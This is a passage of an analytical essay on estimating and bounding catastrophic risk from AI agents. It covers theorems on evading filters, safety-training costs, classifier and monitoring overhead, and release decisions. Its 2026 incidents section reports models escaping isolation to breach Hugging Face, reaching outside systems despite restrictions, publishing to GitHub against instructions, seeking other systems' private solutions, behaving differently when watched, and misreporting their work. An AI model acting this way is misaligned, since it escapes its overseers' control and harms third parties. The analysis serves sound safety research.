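The proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can't answer yes, because the program would then run forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this, but the system can never give that answer. The same argument works if "stops" is replaced with "never enters a harmful state", provided that the system always finishes and does no harm itself.

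This definition of accuracy is much stricter than a probabilistic bound because a single false claim violates it, whereas a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows failures that are rare in use. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that tolerates some error, in which the system's chance of answering "halts" must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability, unless the system always declines to answer. Even then, there is a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but for which the system never gives an answer.

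But that tolerance applies to every program separately, whereas a bound on catastrophe depends on the inputs in the system's operational profile. If customers never submit such a program, the developer loses nothing when the system declines to judge it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of problems. They also speculate that general-purpose systems might encounter questions about themselves.

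Their distinction between accuracy and trust is useful even without the theorem. A system can be accurate even if no one can show that it is, just as an agent can meet a limit even if its developer can't demonstrate that it does.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that screen requests to an untrusted model. It proves that for some models, an attacker can disguise harmful requests so that no filter can tell them from innocent ones, if the filter must run much faster than the model and let most innocent requests through. The proof assumes there are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The model has enough time to solve these puzzles, but the filter doesn't. A related theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, and it applies even to some filters with more computing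 time than the model.

These theorems show that such models exist, but not whether a developer's own model is one of them or how often a filter will fail in ordinary use. They therefore neither give a probability of catastrophe nor rule out a bound on it. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, but point out that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. A developer that wants a bound against attackers needs evidence that nobody can exploit its model in this way.

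The theorem about requests does show that a developer might have to give the filter as much computing power as the model, reject more innocent requests, or study the model's internals instead of relying on an outside filter. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use an untrusted model if a trusted one of equal ability were available to guard it. One answer is that checking a plan can take less work than finding one, but their result on checking answers shows that this isn't always true.

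Other claims of impossibility depend even more on their definitions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever, because no algorithm can keep a certificate valid through every change that a general system makes to itself. It accepts that people can check a single fixed version. A developer whose claim covers twelve months does not need a permanent certificate, but it would have to prevent the agent from rewriting itself during that time, which would restrict the agent's capability.

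*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete even when some error is allowed. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, but particular cases can be easy, and a developer has to verify only its own system. The paper also claims that safe policies make up a zero share of all possible policies. Since training doesn't pick a policy at random, we can infer little from that share about the chance that training produces a safe one.

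### When safety makes a system more useful

If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the task, the agent will finish about 37% of its tasks. If better training reduces that chance to 1 in 10,000, it will finish about 90%. The same training might also make dangerous mistakes rarer, in which case the agent would become both more capable and safer.

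Image classifiers show a similar effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which adding adversarial images to normal training made a classifier better at labelling ordinary ones. More capable models can also be harder to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, although data quality and training method mattered more than size.

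This benefit runs out long before the strictest bounds. If the agent's chance of a catastrophe falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion per task, no customer will notice a difference in its work. But customers may notice evidence that the risk is low. A hospital that would never let an untested agent touch live records might give it access once the developer had demonstrated a low enough risk, and the agent could then do more useful work.

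### Safety measures that allow more dangerous systems

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne worry about that wider use. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls from a height that kills her instead of one that breaks a few bones. Their argument has four premises: a serious failure will happen; it will be worse if AI is more powerful by then; safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful; and we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

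Whether this argument works depends on how long development continues. Suppose a failure in the first generation of AI would kill 10,000 people, a failure in each later generation would kill ten times as many as in the one before, and development stops after the first failure. The table compares a 50% chance of failure per generation with a 10% chance.

| Generations built if none fails | Expected deaths with a 50% chance | Expected deaths with a 10% chance |
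|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155,000 | 91,000 |
| 4 | 780,000 | 820,000 |
| 6 | 19.5 million | 66.4 million |

The safeguards reduce deaths if development ends after three generations but increase them if it continues to six. This reversal happens even though failure isn't certain, since with the safeguards there is a 53% chance that all six generations are safe.

The result changes if safety improves as fast as the danger grows. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and falls tenfold with each generation, expected deaths over six generations are below 6,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is possible, because safety measures depend on fallible people and get harder to improve as they approach perfection. Their doubt is reasonable, since the chance of failure would have to be one in a million by the sixth generation, and that would be hard to demonstrate.

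They also consider measures that limit the damage of a failure, like handles on the rock that a falling climber can grab. They accept that some of these help, but argue that they are also likely to affect when failures happen, and that a later failure will do more damage because AI will be more powerful by then. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments from the argument, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous. They present their conclusion as a puzzle that should make supporters of AI safety say which premise they reject.

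An enforced limit on risk stops a developer from going further when it can't show that the next step is safe enough. But it matters whether the limit applies per task or per year. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, and it may also attract more customers. If a safeguard halves the risk per task and the agent then handles five times as many tasks, the yearly risk rises to two and a half times what it was. A limit per task would allow this. Under a yearly limit, a developer already at the maximum would have to cut its risk per task to a fifth before taking on the extra work.

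## What safeguards have cost in practice

Researchers have measured how much several safeguards reduce a model's capability. The losses range from almost nothing to about half of the model's accuracy on hard problems.

### Safety training and reasoning

The largest losses come from experiments on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an existing reasoning model built from a general-purpose Qwen model. They used 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, drawing on two sets of examples. Every refusal in the DirectRefusal set followed the same short piece of reasoning, while those in the other set, taken from a collection called SafeChain, followed long reasoning.

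| Model | Average accuracy on mathematics and science | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on these tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 7 points.

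The loss in accuracy varied between two other models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. A model called LIMO-32B lost 8 points on the same questions with no gain in safety, as its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

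Some of the loss may come from the short reasoning in the training data rather than from the refusals. A model trained five times over on the same short piece of reasoning may learn to reason less about everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects because they compared their safety-trained models with models that had no further training. Short reasoning may not be the whole explanation either, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

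The idea that safety training reduces ability is older than reasoning models, and Askell and colleagues studied it in 2021 as the "alignment tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models reduced the loss but didn't remove it. SafeChain's creators, by contrast, reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce this result.

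Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. At each training step, their program calculates one change to the model's weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. With s for the safety change and r for the reasoning change, the corrected safety change is

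s − [min(0, s · r) ÷ (r · r)] × r.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1). The second component of s opposes r, so the corrected change is (3, 0). Sun and colleagues prove that this correction prevents the main loss when the steps are small, but the proof covers only the kinds of reasoning task included in training.

In tests on DeepSeek models of several sizes, the method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44% to 93%, while its average capability score fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. That capability average includes a larger fall, from 39.8% to 33.7%, on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The 14-billion-parameter model's capability average rose by half a point, but one more correct answer on a 30-problem mathematics contest accounts for the whole gain.

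The larger drawback was an increase in refusals. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and the safety-trained version refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3% but also lowered the average on two safety tests from 99% to 96%. The reported capability scores appear to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores reported with them match that version's. A developer therefore can't assume that the version with the lower refusal rate would have the same capability scores.

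An Anthropic study from August 2026 also measured capability, but used the results to reject methods that reduced it rather than to estimate how much capability the accepted methods lost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. They tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score without degrading capabilities.

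A method can pass that check and still do noticeable damage. On a 500-question test with accuracy of about 70%, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so accuracy could fall by nearly 8 points and the intervals would still overlap. Anthropic also acknowledges that the accepted methods may have harmed untested abilities.

### Refused requests and computing power

Developers can filter what goes into and comes out of a model without changing the model itself. The main drawbacks are wrongly refused requests and extra computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one AI model to screen requests for help with weapons and another to screen Claude's replies as Claude wrote them. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the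 traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

An improved version refused about 1.7%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a set of prepared attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 0.38% figure is based on about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 0.6%.

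The filters wrongly blocked chemists' questions much more often than other users' questions. They blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry questions in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so a developer can use more computing power to reduce wrongful refusals.

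The next generation of filters needed far less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs and paid people to attack them. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older filters | Real requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
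|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, which read requests and replies separately | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One filter that reads each reply together with its request | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity that passes suspicious cases to a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

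The third design is cheaper than the second for two reasons. A newer version of the expensive filter costs only about a third as much to run, and the design uses it less often. Suppose the newer filter costs 1 unit per conversation. In the third design, a first filter at about a third of that cost reads everything and passes on about 10%, for a total of

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The probe in the fourth design adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. It forwards 5.5% of conversations, so the design uses about 0.055 units of computation in total, an eighth of what the third design uses.

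The newer filters cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% of requests to 0.05%, when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop of 87% because it uses the 0.38% rate from the 2025 study as its baseline. The design that used the least compute refused more requests than the two before it.

The evidence that protection improved is weaker still. If the design that uses the least computing power were as vulnerable as the older filters, attackers would find an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for attackers changed between some of the tests. These differences are too small to explain the saving in computing power, but the ranking of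 the designs by protection could be partly luck.

Monitoring an agent takes more computing than filtering a conversation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run models on the work it covers. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. With a fixed supply of processors, a 20% overhead reduces the amount of monitored work by a sixth.

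The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the newer Astra model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its computing goes to this monitored work. If it were half, the 20% overhead would amount to 10% across the company. False alarms also take up staff time. When the system raises its most urgent alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

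Anthropic puts the overhead of its newest filters at about 1%, roughly a twentieth of the overhead of OpenAI's system. This difference doesn't measure relative efficiency, because Anthropic's filters screen conversations for weapons information, while OpenAI's system monitors long tasks for theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Neither company has published how much harm its system prevents per unit of computing.

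### Abilities withheld from users

A developer can also reduce risk by withholding an ability. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Most users lose nothing from this restriction, but it affects people who defend computer networks, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

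The loss would barely show in an average across all users. If 2% of customers defend networks and the model refuses half of their work, the share of all tasks it completes falls by only about one percentage point. A developer should therefore also report the loss among the affected customers. Giving verified defenders more access can recover some of the value, but the risk then depends partly on how often attackers pass verification.

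Restrictions also affect a developer's own researchers. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, but in August many projects were still waiting to move to secure systems. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

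### How to measure the cost fairly

To measure how much safety training reduces a model's capability, an assessor should compare three copies of the same model. The first gets no further training, the second gets the safety training, and the third gets the same amount of training on harmless examples in the same style. The difference in capability between the second and third copies is the loss caused by the safety content of the training. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a third copy trained on harmless questions with short, fixed reasoning could have shown whether the refusals or the style caused the loss.

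The guarded and unguarded systems should also use the same amount of computing. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks at the first attempt, and monitoring adds 20% to the computing it uses. On 100 tasks, the monitored agent solves 50. The unmonitored agent could use the same extra computing for 20 more attempts at the tasks it failed. If half of these also succeed, it solves 60. A test that gives both agents one attempt per task would miss this 10-task difference.

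The test tasks should resemble the work that users value. Sun and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 22.3% on requests that resemble harmful ones, while Anthropic measured 0.05% on ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from these figures which system refuses more. As with failure rates, measuring the total loss requires a sample of real requests, each weighted by how much it matters to its user.

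The assessor should then vary the strictness of each safeguard and plot the remaining risk against the capability lost. Sharma and colleagues did part of this by limiting how many harmless requests their filters could refuse and choosing the thresholds that caught the most attacks. This prevents a strict filter from looking better than a lenient one just because it refuses more, but it gives only one point on each curve. Suppose filter A catches 95% of attacks and filter B catches 90% when each refuses 0.1% of harmless requests. If each refuses 1%, A might catch 96% and B 99.9%. A developer that needs a strict bound would choose B, even though A catches more attacks at the 0.1% refusal rate.

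Counting successful attacks can also understate how much a filter protects. Attackers often have to disguise a request to get it past the filter, and the disguise can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

### Comparing two thresholds

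Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its developer must choose between two thresholds for the same filter.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests passed each day | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused each day | 500 | 5,000 |

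Harmful requests are so rare that most refusals are mistakes under either threshold. The strict threshold blocks nine more harmful requests a day, but also 4,500 more harmless ones, or 500 for each additional harmful request. If each mistaken refusal costs $2 in lost value, the extra ones cost about $3.3 million a year.

To calculate how much the strict threshold reduces the risk, the developer has to know how often a harmful request that gets through leads to a catastrophe. If the chance is one in ten million, the yearly risk is about 3.7 in 10,000 with the lenient threshold and 0.37 in 10,000 with the strict one. Only the strict threshold meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and it costs about $1 million for each 1 in 10,000 of risk removed.

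If the chance is one in a billion, both thresholds meet the limit, and the same reduction in risk costs $100 million. If it is one in 100,000, neither comes close to meeting it. The filter's error rates and the cost of refusals are the same in all three cases.

### From harmful replies to catastrophes

The experiments on filters and safety training don't measure the chance that a harmful reply leads to a catastrophe. Most of the harm they count is far less serious. Huang and colleagues, for example, treat a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful. A model that stops answering such requests may be no less likely to help with a biological weapon, so the accuracy it lost doesn't show how much accuracy a model must lose to make catastrophe less likely.

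The samples are also too small for the strictest bounds. Huang and colleagues scored 1,000 replies, and even a perfect result would have supported a bound no lower than about 3 in 1,000. Anthropic notes that some failures may be so rare that no benchmark for them exists. As with image classifiers, capability losses measured at such high failure rates are a poor guide to the losses under a far stricter bound, because the remaining failures may need different safeguards.

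Sharma and colleagues tried to connect their filters to a larger harm, using a simple model of an attacker who must complete 50 steps to succeed. With full instructions from an unguarded AI, each step works 95% of the time. With the filters, the attacker gets full instructions for 60% of the steps and partial instructions for the rest, and those remaining steps work only half the time. They calculated that the filters make success about 100,000 times less likely.

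They present this as an illustration, and it assumes that one failed step ends the whole attempt. They acknowledge that real attackers could probably recover from some mistakes. If the attacker could notice each failure and repeat the step until it worked, the average number of attempts with the filters would be

30 ÷ 0.95 + 20 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 72,

compared with 50 ÷ 0.95, or about 53, without them. The same filters, at the same cost in refusals and computing, would then give the attacker about a third more work and prevent nothing.

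## Deciding on release and keeping the bound valid

A developer often has to decide on release before it knows how much harm its safeguards prevent. Suppose the developer's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, but its evidence can only support a bound of 1 in 1,000. It can gather more evidence, narrow the agent's use, add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it.

### When the evidence falls short

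Narrowing the use works best when the risk comes from many separate tasks. If the developer got its bound by adding up a small risk for each task, serving a tenth as many customers lowers the bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But if the bound reflects a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster within days, a service a tenth of the size is nearly as dangerous. The developer then has to restrict what the agent can reach or who can use it. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos, a 2026 model with unusual hacking ability. Dean Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the company kept Mythos from general release while firms such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined an effort to patch the vulnerabilities the model had found.

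A new safeguard would have to stop nine in ten of the dangerous actions that existing safeguards miss. Stopping 29 test actions in a row would support that at 95% confidence, but only if the existing safeguards miss all 29.

Waiting costs less if the developer can release something safer in the meantime. With the earlier figures of $90 million a year for the guarded agent and $60 million for the offline one, a three-month wait costs $22.5 million if the developer releases nothing and $7.5 million if it releases the offline agent.

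Delay reduces the risk only if the developer uses the time. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it moved dozens of engineers who had been improving the models' abilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued.

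Giving up the release makes sense when gathering the missing evidence would cost more than the release is worth or would be too dangerous.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

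In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next:

1. In research, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. It no longer allows live internet access during frontier training, because it can't yet rely on the model's own good behaviour.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work.
3. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access.

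During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and has its strongest models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses. As access widens, it relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case.

Internal use can provide a lot of evidence. If 5,000 employees each give the model 20 tasks a day, they complete 3 million tasks in 30 days, enough to support a bound of one in a million per task. But employees aren't typical customers, and few of them will attack the model. Internal use can also be dangerous, since employees can give the model access to the company's code and infrastructure.

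OpenAI does not quantify "sufficient" protection at any stage, but outsiders may soon see more of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while another evaluator, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's own tests.

### Why a bound expires

A bound can lapse when the developer changes the model or gives it a new tool, such as access to a payment system. It can also lapse when the customers or attackers change, or when users discover abilities that the testers missed.

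Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a developer can collect about each version. If it replaces its agent every month, no version completes more than about 30 million tasks, which on their own are too few to support a bound below one in ten million per task. To claim a tighter bound, the developer has to show that evidence from older versions still applies.

A safety case should therefore state in advance when it stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends tying the case to a model version, a deployment context and a level of capability. A model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats should trigger a fresh review.

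The developer may miss some changes unless it measures them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) discusses how to do this for autonomous systems. The safety standard UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may be failing in use. Engineers can then correct a safety case they first based on the "world as imagined".

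For example, the developer might claim in its case that its agent tries to open forbidden files no more than ten times a day on average. The guard stops each attempt, but an increase would suggest that the agent or its tasks had changed. If the attempts are independent and average ten a day, 20 or more will occur by chance on about one day in 290. If the average doubles to 20, more than half of all days will reach that number. A rule that triggers a review at 20 attempts would therefore usually detect the doubling within two days, with a false alarm about every nine or ten months. It would miss any danger that doesn't first appear as an attempt to open forbidden files.

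The developer also has to decide in advance whether the agent keeps running during a review. At full scale, an agent left running would perform another 30 million tasks during a month-long review while the bound is in doubt.

### Updating after a failure

Suppose the agent completes 3 million test tasks without a failure and then fails on the next one. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability rises from about 1.0 to 1.6 in a million. This small change is appropriate if the tests were a fair sample of real use and the developer keeps the same agent.

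An unforeseen kind of failure can matter much more, because it casts doubt on the tests. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that its test tasks represent real use. If they do, assume that the failure rate is one in a million; if they don't, assume that it is one in 10,000. The agent is released and fails within its first 100,000 tasks. The chance of this is about 9.5% if the tests represent real use and nearly 100% if they don't. The developer's confidence in the tests should fall to

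(0.95 × 0.095) ÷ (0.95 × 0.095 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 64%.

The failure rate, averaged over the two possibilities, rises from about 6 to 36 in a million. The count alone would have raised the bound by only about half.

The developer should then review every other claim that relies on the same tests. It can turn the failure into a new test of the repair, but passing that test doesn't restore the old bound, because the next unforeseen failure may be quite different.

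### Failures and decisions in 2026

OpenAI had to rethink its tests after employees used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, because its existing evaluations had missed some of the model's failures. Many safeguards for AI assistants also assume that checking one action at a time is enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but it also published them on the public site GitHub. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

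OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which had no effect because it timed out. The damage might have been limited to that machine, but a harmless outcome is poor evidence that an action was safe, as NASA learned from the eroded seals on its booster rockets.

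OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over several weeks. It didn't say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders can't calculate a bound from this record.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that a safety test can cause harm. OpenAI was running agents with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation and relied on isolation to contain them. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents got past the restrictions and accessed Hugging Face's systems. A bound on the risk from a model therefore has to cover the risk during testing.

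Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI concluded its safety assumptions had been too weak and halted research work until it met stricter requirements. The company later replayed the recorded incident with improved monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring after the incident, so the replay can't show how often the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

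In August OpenAI couldn't rule out, from early tests, that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capability, which includes carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little human guidance. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standards, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

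OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. The model recognised about half of the tests, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. Rodriguez is arguing for stronger regulation, but if her account is right, OpenAI released the model without the evidence needed to bound its behaviour.

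The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically if something went wrong, but it continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the incident, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

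OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published independent results on how well it works. A faster switch wouldn't remove all of September's delay, because part of it came from staff confusion about whether to stop the run.

The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the new version was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good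 for users. The decision shows that tests can stop a release, but it reveals little about what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

### Competition and government caps

A company that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a rule, one careless release could weaken standards across the industry.

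In *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports the group's example, in which three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. With assessments and caps, the chance falls to about 40%. Both probabilities are judgments, and even the lower one is about 4,000 times the developer's yearly limit of 1 in 10,000.

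Gan built a model on this example to explain why companies would race even though a catastrophe would destroy them all. Each one bears only part of the risk that its speed adds, but keeps the full advantage of arriving early. It accepts a month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard, meaning the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The required reduction is

N × r + k × (N − 1) × s,

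where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, k measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and s is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and s = 0.5, the result is about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three equally, nobody would gain a lead and the industry would count all of the risk, so a month of delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%.

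| Pace of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race for 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows down and the others respond | 57% |
| A common rule delays arrival by up to 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the companies jointly | 6% |

Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so it wouldn't slow the race in his model. If audits led each company to raise the share of its computing that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would race faster.

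These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose the value of k to make racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, so the model is not a test of whether competition causes them to do that. The rule that brings the risk down to 6% cuts that share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt, and takes 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

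In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for common safety thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each level of capability, starting with evidence that people can monitor the model. They say that OpenAI's September pause hurt the company competitively, and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They give no values for the thresholds and no limit on the probability of catastrophe.

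Companies would measure capability partly by perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help them compare their progress, but it can't replace tests of behaviour, because two models trained further from the same base model could differ greatly in honesty even though the base model's perplexity is the same for both.

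Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the same day. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the legislation would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

### The case against slowing down

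Amodei rejects a full pause. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and expects the technology to bring great benefits. Gan's model doesn't address these objections, because it covers only domestic companies and leaves out the benefits to customers.

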